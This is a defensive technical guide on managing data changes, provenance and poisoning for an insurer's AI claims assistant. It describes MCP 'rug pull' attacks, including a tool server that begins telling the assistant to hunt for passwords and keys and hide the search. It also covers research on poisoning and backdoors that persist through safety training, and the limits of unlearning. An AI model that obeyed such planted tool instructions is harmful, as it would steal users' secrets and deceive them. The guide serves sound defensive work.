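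Keeping the hash is riskier for short pieces of personal data. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics processor can hash them all within seconds to find the one that matches. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the record.

After any of these deletions, the insurer can no longer reproduce the old dataset exactly. Losing one picture in 3 million hardly matters for training, but the start-up check will fail unless it allows for documented gaps. An intruder could abuse that exception to destroy evidence of tampering. The insurer should therefore require two people to approve each deletion from a snapshot, and should record their names in the append-only log without copying the deleted content into it.

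## Approving and releasing changes

The insurer's lockfile fixes which version of each source the claims assistant uses, but a program writes a new lockfile every day. The insurer therefore needs a procedure for deciding which new versions go into it:

1. Notice the change, by comparing each delivery with the last one and reading the supplier's announcements.
2. Decide which class of change it is.
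3. Test the new version against the current one.
4. Release it to a small share of claims.
5. Watch the results for a fixed time.
6. Give it to everyone, or go back to the old version.

### Four classes of change

| Class | Example | Who approves it | Can approval be automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refresh | Tonight's price table has 2,000 new prices | A program | Yes, if the table passes every check |
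| New format | The vendor splits one column into two | The engineer who maintains the import program | Only for an extra column that no program reads |
| New meaning | Prices start to include tax | The head of repairs | No |
| New owner or method | The vendor starts estimating missing prices with a model | The head of repairs, after reviewing the register entry and trust tier | No |

A program can detect a change in the data's format but often misses a change in its meaning. The insurer should therefore treat a delivery as routine only if it passes every check and the vendor has announced nothing unusual. A change that fits two classes belongs in the stricter one. For example, if the vendor adds a column called "price with tax", someone should ask whether the meaning of the old price column has changed.

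This problem predates chatbots. Sculley and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called such inputs "unstable data dependencies" and warned that even improving an input can harm the system that uses it. Suppose the vendor's bumper prices have always been 5% too low, and the insurer has set the assistant to add 5%. When the vendor corrects its prices, the insurer's estimates become 5% too high.

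### Testing the new version

The lowest-risk test is to run the old and new versions on the same past claims, because no customer sees the results. Suppose the insurer replays 500 recent estimates, each with five parts. If 1% of prices have changed, about 5% of the estimates, or 25, should differ. The program could accept the result if between 10 and 40 estimates differ and otherwise send it to a person. After the January price revision almost every estimate will differ, so the head of repairs should check whether the differences look like a price revision or added tax.

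A replay can't show how handlers and customers will react to the new estimates, so the insurer should next use the new table for 5% of claims. It should choose them by claim number, so that no customer gets estimates from both tables. The other 95% serve as a comparison. If a hailstorm brings in unusual damage that day, it will affect both groups. This stage can run during the one-day holding period, so it adds no further delay.

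The insurer should decide beforehand what result would make it return to the previous table. Suppose the assistant writes 4,000 estimates a day and handlers normally correct 4% of them. The small group gets 200 estimates, so about eight corrections are normal. If the insurer goes back whenever there are 14 or more corrections in a day, it will stop a good table on about one day in 30. It will stop a table that doubles the correction rate about three quarters of the time.

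Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a fault affects one estimate in 1,000, there is only an 18% chance that it appears at all among 200 estimates. The insurer trains a new adapter only a few times a year, so it can keep each one at 5% for two weeks. It can't do that with a nightly price table, so it has to rely more on the earlier checks.

The insurer can undo a change quickly if it only has to restore yesterday's lockfile. But if the format has changed, the new import program may not be able to read the old table. The engineer should first release a program that reads both formats, and switch to the new tables only after that program has worked for a few days.

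### The Cloudflare outage

Many websites send their traffic through Cloudflare, which speeds up delivery and blocks attacks. On November 18, 2025, a faulty data file of Cloudflare's own disrupted much of its network. No attacker was involved. Cloudflare's unusually detailed account (2025) shows how a routine refresh can go wrong.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each website visitor is a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses for this estimate. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

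That morning, engineers began changing the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables they could already access. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, so the file contained duplicate features.

The proxy, the software that handles traffic, had set aside memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, which would mean about 120 features, but also that it contained more than 200. Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.

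Two versions of the proxy were in use at the time. The new one crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used this score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
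| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff move two affected services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier version |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide, and most services recover |
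| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The outage was hard to diagnose because the engineers were updating the database gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff first suspected a large attack. This seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down too.

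### Which controls would have stopped it

**Testing the permissions change.** Cloudflare released the permissions change in stages, but the file built from the database went everywhere at once. If engineers had run the query on one updated part of the database and compared the result with the previous file, they would have seen the duplicates. They would have needed to know that the file depended on that query, the kind of link that lineage records contain.

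A rule that each feature may appear only once would have blocked the file before its release. A limit of 200 features would also have blocked it, but that limit would let through a file with 120 features, half of them duplicates.

**Releasing the file in stages.** Cloudflare could have sent each file to 1% of its machines and waited a minute. The new proxy would have crashed on those machines only. The old proxy produced no errors, so a test that counted errors would have missed its problem. To catch it, Cloudflare would also have had to watch the scores, which all dropped to zero.

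**Keeping the last good file.** The proxy could have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one. Its information about bots would have been five minutes old at first and a few hours old at worst. This is probably the most valuable control because it works even if nobody knows what is wrong.

A switch to turn off the bot model would have let staff keep websites available without bot scores. But they took about two hours to identify the file as the cause, and until then they might not have known which switch to use.

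A hash or signature wouldn't have helped, since the file was exactly what Cloudflare's own program had produced. Cloudflare has said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and add more kill switches. Its list of planned fixes doesn't include releasing the feature file in stages.

### Data contracts

The feature file and the proxy had incompatible limits, and a written agreement between the teams responsible for them might have exposed this. A data contract is an agreement between supplier and user on a feed's format, meaning, quality limits and notice of changes. The insurer's contract with its parts vendor could include these terms:

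| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Fields | Seven named columns; each price is in US dollars, for one part, before tax |
| Limits | 190,000 to 210,000 rows, each part number once, no missing prices |
| Delivery | By 3 a.m., signed, with a date and serial number |
| New format | 30 days' notice and a sample file |
| New meaning, owner or method | 90 days' notice, with old and new tables side by side for the last 30 |
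| Errors | A phone call within four hours of discovery |
| Breach | The insurer keeps using its last good table, and the vendor sends a corrected one within a working day |

A program can check the fields, limits and delivery time every night. The limits in the contract are wider than those in the insurer's own checks, because an unusual table isn't necessarily a breach. The notice periods work only if the vendor is honest and its staff know what counts as a change. An employee who alters the data-cleaning procedure may not think of it as a change to the product, so the contract should mention cleaning explicitly.

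The side-by-side period is worth paying for. If the vendor delivers prices with and without tax for 30 days, the insurer can rerun its claims with both tables and change its own software before the vendor withdraws the old table.

Some suppliers will refuse to sign. A vendor with thousands of customers may not want a separate notice period for each, and a volunteer who maintains a public dataset has no reason to accept any obligation. The insurer can first ask for something smaller, such as a version number in each file or a place on a mailing list for changes. It should also write down its assumptions about the feed and test every delivery against them. These tests replace most of the daily checks in a signed agreement, but they don't give the insurer advance notice of changes.

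The insurer should then rely less on the source. Without a contract, the price table would fall from tier 1 to tier 2, because nobody would be accountable for the manufacturers' figures. A handler would have to check each price before it reached a customer. If that takes too much time, the insurer should look for another vendor.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The insurer might also connect its assistant to a tool the vendor runs, such as a search for discontinued parts. It would usually do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server sends the assistant a description of each tool, and the model uses these descriptions to select a tool and work out how to use it. The descriptions are therefore external data that works much like instructions, and the server's owner can rewrite them at any time.

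In a rug pull, a supplier offers a harmless tool, waits until the user has approved it, and then changes it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned of this attack in April and advised users to pin tool descriptions with a hash. *ETDI* (2025) explains that the attack works because, after the first approval, standard MCP software typically doesn't fetch the full description again before each use and compare it with the approved one. The paper gives the example of a wallpaper program that keeps the version number 1.0 while its supplier adds a search for financial documents.

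Approval can fail even when a user has read everything. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in the programming tool Cursor, which asked users to approve each MCP entry in a project's settings. Cursor attached the approval to the entry's name, so anyone who could edit the shared project could later replace the command under that name, and Cursor would run it without asking. The researchers reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on July 29. Since then, any change to an entry, even an added space, has required new approval.

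A single inspection isn't enough, as a more recent case shows. In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) examined an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. After three ordinary uses, it began sending the assistant instructions to look for passwords and keys and hide the search from the user. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice would have seen only the harmless version. On August 10, 2026, one GitHub account proposed adding the server or related files to public software projects 23 times in 74 minutes. None of the proposals had been merged through GitHub when Fogel reviewed them, so the case shows an attempt and not a successful theft.

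The Model Context Protocol itself offers little protection. A draft of the protocol forbids servers to vary their list of tools as a side effect of other requests, but a malicious server can ignore this. The draft's list of duties for the software that connects to a server doesn't include getting approval again after a change. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without approval, and that users often don't know.

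The insurer can add the missing step itself. When someone approves a tool, a program should hash the tool's name, full description, and input and output definitions, and record the hash in the lockfile. The program should compute the hash again whenever the assistant fetches the descriptions. If the new hash differs from the recorded one, the program should block the tool until a person has compared the old and new text.

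Most alarms will come from suppliers who have only improved the wording of a tool's description. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's blog post, suggests sending a change to an ordinary approval queue if the version number has also changed, and alerting security staff if it hasn't. This is a sensible way to decide which changes to read first, but an attacker can raise the version number too, so the tool should stay blocked in both cases.

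*ETDI* also proposes that suppliers sign their tool definitions and give each version a permanent identifier. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, explains that any functional change would then need a new signature from the supplier and new authorisation from the user. The signature would stop an outsider from altering the definition, but only the new authorisation helps against a dishonest supplier, who can sign anything.

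A hash of the tool's description doesn't detect changes in what the tool does. In 2025, a counterfeit package for sending email through the Postmark service gained users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing messages, according to Fogel. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reported 1,500 downloads a week. Users could have avoided that update by pinning the package to an earlier version. The insurer can't pin the code on a server that the vendor runs, so it should limit what the tool may receive and check what it returns.

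Microsoft (2026) announced in May that developers would be able to add, update or retire tools on their MCP servers without republishing the Microsoft 365 Copilot agents that use them. According to Microsoft, administrators see a notice in such an agent's details that its tools can change while it runs. This notice doesn't replace a review of each change, so the insurer should use such an agent for payments only if it can block changed tools until someone has approved them.

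### Feeds that have to be fresh

Reviews and waiting periods don't suit data that loses its value within hours. Suppose the insurer subscribes to a list of 50,000 bank accounts that other insurers have linked to fraud. The supplier updates the list every ten minutes, and the assistant refuses to pay any account on it.

If the insurer held each update for a day, it might pay two fraudulent claims a month that a current list would have stopped. At $3,000 each, the delay would cost $6,000 a month. A ten-minute delay would cost about $42 a month if the fraudulent payments are spread evenly over the day. The insurer can therefore afford a short staged release but not a daily review.

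It can also set automatic limits. The program could accept an update only if it adds at most 200 accounts, removes at most 100, and contains no duplicates. Additions and removals also need daily limits, because the supplier sends 144 updates a day and an attacker who added 200 accounts each time could add 28,800. The program could also reject any update that lists the insurer's own accounts or those of its regular garages.

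When an update fails, the assistant should keep using the last good list. This is safe for a few hours, but the list gets older while everything appears to work. The program should alert staff after an hour and, after six hours, send every payment to a handler. It should also distinguish "no information" from "no fraud". Without such a distinction, Cloudflare's old proxy recorded a missing score as zero, which its customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot.

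The stop switch should make the assistant ignore the list and send all payments to handlers until someone turns the list back on. A single person on duty should be allowed to use it without approval, because a false alarm only slows payments down. The switch also has to work when other systems have failed. During the Cloudflare outage, most customers couldn't log in to their control panel because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down.

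An emergency update will sometimes exceed the limits. If investigators uncover a large fraud ring, the supplier may add 3,000 accounts at once, and the program will reject the update just when it is most useful. The duty manager could then accept the new accounts provisionally, so that the assistant refers payments to those accounts to a handler instead of refusing them. An honest customer whose account is on the list by mistake would wait a little longer but still get paid.

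The same approach works for other urgent changes. Suppose the vendor calls at noon to say it has mixed up the part numbers of 300 brake components. The insurer can skip the holding period and cut the staged release to 15 minutes, but it should still run the automatic checks, which take seconds. Even during its outage, Cloudflare tested the old file before sending it out. Two named people should approve the change, and the head of repairs should review it the next day. If the insurer needs this emergency route every week, its normal procedure is too slow, and staff will soon use the emergency route for ordinary changes.

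## Tracing and removing bad data

Even careful checks and staged releases will let some bad data through. When that happens, the insurer should respond in this order:

1. Stop taking in data by any route the bad item may have used.
2. Switch to the last good snapshot.
3. Find everything derived from the item.
4. Decide what to rebuild.
5. Inform the people affected.
6. Close the route for good.

Suppose the insurer still lets a program copy repair bulletins from the shared mailbox into the wiki. On March 3, a stranger emails the mailbox a long, false bulletin claiming that on one popular make of car, both headlamps must always be replaced if one is damaged. The program publishes the bulletin as a wiki page. On March 20, a handler asks why an estimate includes an undamaged headlamp. By then, the page has been split into 14 passages, included in 17 nightly versions of the index, retrieved for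 2,300 answers and used in fine-tuning one model.

### The first few hours

The wiki's history lists only the import program as the author, so staff can't yet tell where the text came from. They should pause both import programs, the AI agent's account and the nightly index build. Before anyone hides the page, they should save a copy of it, its history and the recent emails in the mailbox, which they will need to trace how the text reached the wiki.

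The last index without the page dates from March 2. The insurer only needs to change the lockfile entries for the wiki index and the adapter, along with anything those two require, such as an older embedding model. It shouldn't restore the whole March 2 lockfile, because that would also bring back the old price table, in which up to 17% of prices are now out of date.

The March 2 index also lacks about 1,000 genuine edits, made at a rate of 60 a day, so the insurer should use it for hours, not weeks. Deleting the 14 passages from the current index would be faster and would keep those edits, but it could leave other bad passages in place, because nobody knows yet whether the stranger sent more bulletins.

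### Finding what came from the page

The insurer can now follow its lineage records forward from the page.

| Question | Record that answers it | Result | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how did the text enter? | Wiki history and import log | March 3, by email | Nobody knows which snapshot is the last good one |
| Which passages came from it? | Splitting record | 14 | Staff search the index for the page's wording |
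| Which indexes contain them? | Indexing record | 17 | A program searches every stored index |
| Which answers retrieved them? | Answer log | 2,300 | All 170,000 answers since March 4 are suspect |
| Which models learned from the page? | Manifest of each training set | 1 | Every model trained since March 3 is suspect |
| Who received the answers? | Claim numbers in the answer log | A list of handlers and customers | The insurer can only issue a general notice |

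Without the splitting record, the insurer could still find the page's sentences by running a text search on the index, which would take an afternoon. Without the answer log, it would have to check 170,000 answers instead of 2,300. At one minute each, that would take more than 2,800 hours instead of 38. If the insurer had at least logged the questions and kept the 17 indexes, a program could repeat each search on the index in use on the day the question was asked and identify most of the 2,300 answers.

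The figure of 2,300 leaves out answers that the page influenced through the fine-tuned model. On March 12, the insurer finished training a new adapter on its captioned pictures and on 20,000 questions and answers that a program had written from wiki pages, including 70 from the false page. The assistant has since used this adapter for 5% of claims, or about 4,000 answers in eight days, and may have repeated the false rule in some of them without retrieving the page. The insurer can find all the answers produced with this adapter by the lockfile hash it stores with each one.

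Answers can also become sources. If a handler pasted an answer into another wiki page, that page and anything derived from it need the same search. The search is complete when it finds nothing new.

### Repairing the index and the answers

The insurer should build a new index from today's wiki, leaving out the false page and every other unchecked bulletin from the mailbox. It should keep the 17 old indexes to explain past answers, but add their hashes to a list of snapshots that the assistant must refuse to load. Otherwise, an engineer who rolls back to the March 15 index because of an unrelated fault in April would restore the false page.

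A program can then ask the assistant the 2,300 questions again, using the new index and the previous adapter. It should compare the recommended parts and prices rather than the wording, which may differ each time. Suppose 400 recommendations change, and in 90 of those cases the insurer has already paid for a second headlamp, at a total cost of $36,000. Customers may have lost more, because a higher estimate can lead an insurer to write off an old car that was worth repairing. The insurer should contact those customers first, with the corrected estimate and a way to reopen the claim. It should also tell the handlers that the rule was false, because they may remember it long after the page is gone.

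The mailbox import should resume only if an employee approves each bulletin, because blocking the stranger's address or the false page's hash would stop only an exact repeat.

### The LAION-5B withdrawal

The insurer can do all this because it controls every copy of its index. The publisher of a public dataset doesn't have that control, which became a serious problem after the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material.

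*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) looked for abuse images using perceptual and cryptographic hashes of known images, searches for similar pictures, and a machine-learning classifier. The researchers did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The full number was probably higher. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, although developers may have downloaded the pictures earlier.

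LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down on December 19, 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) called this a temporary measure. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings from the press, only a day before publication. Earlier notice would have given it time to prepare, but it still couldn't have deleted other people's copies. It could only urge everyone to delete the dataset or remove the suspected links.

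Publishing a corrected list was also difficult. Thiel explained to Hendrix that the site kept a public record of every change, so removing only the bad links would have shown readers exactly which ones they were. LAION took eight months to solve this. It had hashed the original pictures in early 2023 to defend against split-view poisoning. It compared those hashes with about 16 million from child protection organisations and found 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It removed these along with about 65 million others that its filters had marked as suspicious, so that comparing the old and new lists wouldn't single out the illegal ones. Anyone with an old copy can make the same comparison and delete any links missing from the new list.

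LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. It is an upper bound only for files that the child protection organisations already knew about. The comparison would have missed resized copies of those files and abuse that nobody had reported.

LAION could not confirm that holders of old copies had followed its advice. Users must state their affiliation before downloading the cleaned dataset, which should give LAION people to contact if it has to recall data again.

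Finding the models trained on LAION-5B was harder still. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing these models where feasible, but no software linked them to the dataset. Thiel estimated that people had probably built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. That was more than eight months after the finding, and the removal did not affect copies already downloaded.

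Even when a site links models to datasets, the link may point to the wrong version. Hugging Face lists idefics-80b-instruct among the models trained on one of the cleaned LAION datasets, but it last updated that model in October 2023, ten months before LAION released the cleaned data. The site probably carried the old dataset's links over to the new one. Someone who relied on this list would wrongly conclude that the model had learned only from cleaned data.

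### Whether poison survives later training

After removing the 14 passages, the insurer can search its index to confirm that they are gone. It can't search a model's parameters this way, so it has to test the model's behaviour, and it may not know which behaviour to test for.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether later training removes the effect of poisoned data, using models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned it into a chatbot by training it first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

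| Attack | Planted behaviour | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish when a trigger appears | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt when a trigger appears | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers one product or states a false fact, without any trigger | A consistent bias towards the planted answer |
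| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests when a trigger appears | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The denial-of-service attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

Belief manipulation most closely resembles the false headlamp rule. It affects every user who asks about the subject, and the poisoned text is ordinary English that most filters would probably let through.

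These results are limited because the models saw only about 5% of the data that their full versions would train on, and the researchers counted any measurable effect, however weak, as persistent. They also suspect that their models were too weak to learn the jailbreak properly, so the attack's failure is not strong evidence that safety training removes such attacks. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that backdoors survived safety training, but they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning.

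*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites this study and the one by Souly and colleagues as showing that poison survives later training. That overstates Souly's result, since later training almost eliminated one of the backdoors in that study. The paper also points out that both studies measured only the text that chatbots write. An assistant that can pay claims might also learn a harmful action, and tests of text alone don't show whether later training would remove it.

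### How well unlearning works

Unlearning is attractive because it can avoid the cost of retraining. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

Poisoned data is a demanding test of unlearning methods because it can change a model's behaviour even if the model hasn't memorised it. Many tests only measure whether the model can still repeat the deleted text. Yoon and colleagues therefore consider poisoning an especially informative test.

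Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested unlearning methods by applying each one to a set of items that were all poisoned, then checking whether the attack still worked. The methods often failed, across several kinds of attack and model. They conclude that unlearning is not yet "ready for prime time" and currently has little advantage over retraining.

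*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers whose training data contained deliberately wrong labels or hidden trigger patterns. The results varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of wrongly labelled pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer remove their influence without making the model less accurate.

*BackFlush* (2026) reports a more promising result. In its tests, adding extra data to a language model and then removing it also removed existing backdoors. Afterwards, attacks worked about 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%. However, measuring an attack's success rate requires knowing its trigger, so an operator that doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the method has worked on its own model.

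Tests may also miss what an attacker could recover. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* criticises current benchmarks for asking only direct questions about the deleted material, without trying to extract it by other means. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a new problem that unlearning can introduce, in which a dishonest supplier could make a model appear to have forgotten something until a trigger brings it back. An operator should therefore test and approve a repaired model as it would any other new version.

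### Finding only some of the poison

Retraining without the bad items works only if somebody has identified enough of them. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining failed to remove the effect even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated items, because the new model learned from the remaining 20%.

If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the developer found and removed 80% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough to create the backdoor in Souly's experiments.

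Unlearning can sometimes do better here, because it may weaken the whole behaviour and not only the effect of the known items. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the poisoned items. The method can also damage the model. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) report that it reduced accuracy by 5.68% on average in their tests, compared with 1.41% for their improved version.

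Before it trains again, the insurer therefore needs to find every training example that came from the mailbox, because the 70 from the known page may not be the only bad ones.

### Choosing a remedy for a model

During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. If the bad data arrived late in the run, they can restart training from a checkpoint saved before it.

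| Remedy | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter and train a new one | Hours or days | High, if the insurer has found the bad examples |
| Retrain from a checkpoint | Everything after the checkpoint | High, if the checkpoint predates every bad item and the developer has found them all |
| Retrain from scratch | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model | High, if the developer has found the bad items |
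| Unlearning | Far less than retraining | Low, because tests may miss what remains |
| Withdrawal | Loss of the service until there is a replacement | High for copies the operator controls, none for the others |

A checkpoint helps most when a developer added the bad data as a separate batch near the end of training. If 250 poisoned documents are instead scattered randomly through the run, the first one appears on average after 0.4% of the training, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of it. The developer also needs a record of the order in which the model saw the data to tell which checkpoints are clean.

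The insurer should withdraw its new adapter on March 20 and go back to the previous one, which causes little disruption because the new one handles only 5% of claims. It can then remove the bad examples and retrain the adapter from the same licensed model. If this takes two days and costs $1,000, unlearning would save at most that much time and money and leave doubts about the result, so it isn't worth trying.

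Because the insurer knows what the false page claimed, it can test the repair directly. It could ask the new adapter and the one from before March 3 the same 200 questions about headlamps, with retrieval turned off. If the new adapter recommends a second headlamp more often, some of the bad examples are probably still in the training data.

The insurer has fewer options if the poison is in the licensed model itself. It can't retrain that model, but it can ask the developer which versions are affected and whether an earlier one is clean. If the developer can't answer, the insurer must either switch to another model, which means training a new adapter and retesting the prompt, or limit the assistant to drafting answers that a handler checks.

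## Testing whether the controls work

The insurer had rules for approving claims pages, but one import program bypassed them, and the false headlamp bulletin stayed in the wiki for 17 days. An auditor who only read the rules wouldn't have noticed the bypass, so anyone assessing the controls should watch them operate.

### Four drills

| Drill | What the auditor does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an answer | Picks 30 random answers from the past three months | Staff find the exact source text behind all 30, within 15 minutes each |
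| Alter a record | Makes six changes in a test copy | The expected check catches the five detectable changes before the assistant can use them |
| Roll back | Declares last night's price table bad, without warning | The previous table is back in use within 15 minutes, and no other source has changed |
| Publish without permission | Attempts seven forbidden changes | All seven fail, and a person receives an alert within an hour |

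The auditor should choose the examples. Employees who did not build the system should do the tracing and the rollback, because this tests whether the records are usable when the engineers who built it are away.

In the first drill, staff should open the stored text and recompute its hash, because the name of a source doesn't show what the assistant read. A sample of 30 answers would include at least one untraceable answer 96% of the time if one in ten were untraceable, but only 26% of the time if one in a hundred were. The auditor should also pick one wiki page and ask for every answer that used it, because the insurer needs to run the same search after finding a bad page.

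The second drill tests one check at a time:

| Change in the test copy | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| One pixel of a stored picture | Hash in the manifest |
| A picture, together with its hash in the manifest | Signature on the manifest |
| All prices up by 20%, in a correctly signed table | Limit on the share of prices that change in one night |
| One manufacturer's prices up by 0.5% a night for 30 nights | Comparison with last month's snapshot |
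| A claims deadline, changed directly in the wiki's database | Comparison of the exported page with the approved text |
| A believable false caption, added before anyone hashed the file | Probably none |

If a check other than the intended one catches the change, the auditor should find out why, since the intended check may be switched off. An unaltered copy should also pass without an alarm, because a check that rejects everything would catch every change. The test copy needs its own storage and passwords so that false prices can't reach a customer.

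The rollback drill measures the time from the auditor's report of the bad table to the assistant's first estimate using the previous table. If the assistant writes 4,000 estimates in a ten-hour day, a 15-minute rollback lets through 100 more bad ones. Once a year, the insurer should repeat the drill with the usual engineer absent and the normal login page switched off. Many Cloudflare customers were unable to use their normal login page during the 2025 outage.

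For the last drill, the auditor needs written permission and a test area with the same access rules as the real wiki and storage. The seven attempts could be:

- a contractor edits a claims rule
- a page owner approves her own edit
- the AI agent publishes a summary
- the vendor's account overwrites last month's price table
- an import program logs in with yesterday's password
- an engineer changes the wiki's database directly
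- a stranger emails a repair bulletin to the shared mailbox.

The controls fail the drill if any attempt succeeds, because an attacker needs only one route. Afterwards, two authorised employees should publish a page in the normal way to check that the attempts didn't fail only because the wiki was down.

### Three measures

Drills show how the controls worked on one day. Between drills, the insurer can track a few numbers.

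*Provenance coverage = retrieved passages with a complete record ÷ all retrieved passages*

A record is complete if it names the page, its revision, the editor, the time of export and the version of the cleaning program, and if the stored text matches its hash. The insurer should measure coverage by retrievals rather than index entries. Suppose 190,000 of its 200,000 passages (95%) have complete records. If the other 10,000 account for 10,000 of the 50,000 retrievals a day, coverage is only 80%. Even at 98% coverage, if each answer uses five passages and the gaps are spread at random, only about 90% of answers will have five complete records.

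*Detection rate = test changes caught by the expected check before use ÷ test changes that a check should catch*

The insurer should report this figure together with the number of false alarms per 100 unaltered deliveries, because stricter limits improve the figure but also cause more false alarms.

*Exposed estimates = estimates per hour × (hours until detection + hours until rollback)*

At 400 estimates an hour, a fault that staff notice after three hours and undo in 15 minutes exposes 1,300 estimates. Halving the rollback time would spare 50 of them, and halving the detection time would spare 600. Once rollback takes minutes, further money should go into detection.

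Staff can improve the first measure by filling gaps with guesses. The insurer should therefore let them write "unknown" without blame, count those records as incomplete, and check a sample of the rest.

### What the official guidance asks for

The joint guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025 is the most detailed official advice on AI data. It recommends ten practices, and an auditor can ask for evidence of each.

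| Practice | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | A traced answer |
| Verify integrity in storage and transport | A hash check that catches an altered file |
| Sign original data and later revisions | The signature of the person who made a change |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | A list of the machines that process the data and who can log in |
| Classify data and control access | Failed attempts to publish without permission |
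| Encrypt data | Settings for stored and transmitted files |
| Store data securely | The certificate for the storage device's encryption |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Training examples with personal details masked |
| Delete data securely | The erasure record for a retired drive |
| Reassess risks continually | The date and findings of the last assessment |

Encryption, secure storage, masking and deletion mainly keep data confidential, so an encrypted price can still be wrong. None of the ten practices covers restoring an earlier version, so an organisation could follow them all and still fail the rollback drill.

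Australia and seven other countries issued broader advice on AI supply chains in March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition, recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until it has passed automated tests. It also advises customers to require a bill of materials and negotiate audit rights in their contracts. Audit rights would let the insurer run the tracing drill at its parts vendor. The guidance includes questions for suppliers, such as how they ensure nobody has tampered with their training data. A supplier can answer that vaguely, so the insurer should also ask for a demonstration.

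In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 fields for an AI bill of materials. Ten of them describe datasets, including provenance, licence, sensitivity and hash. The list has fields for a model's version and date but not for a dataset's. Comparing hashes shows whether two copies of a dataset differ, but not which is newer, so the insurer should add a date.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA followed in July with a new baseline for software in general. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, the baseline adds hashes, licences and the author's signature, and authors should distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. The baseline applies to AI systems but has no fields specific to them.

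### Which demands are binding

| Document | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of May 2025 and March 2026; G7 list; CISA baseline | The practices and fields described above | Advice, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| NIST SP 800-218A, from the US standards institute | Secure development of AI models, including checks on training data | Voluntary |
| Baseline requirements from ETSI, a European standards body | Security throughout an AI system's life | Voluntary |
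| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system of policies, responsibilities and reviews for managing AI | Voluntary; outside auditors can certify it |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Methods for measuring and managing data quality | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Governance of training, validation and test data for high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and resistance to attacks, including data poisoning, for high-risk systems | Law, from the same dates |
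| EU summary of training content | A public summary from developers of general-purpose models | Law since August 2025 |
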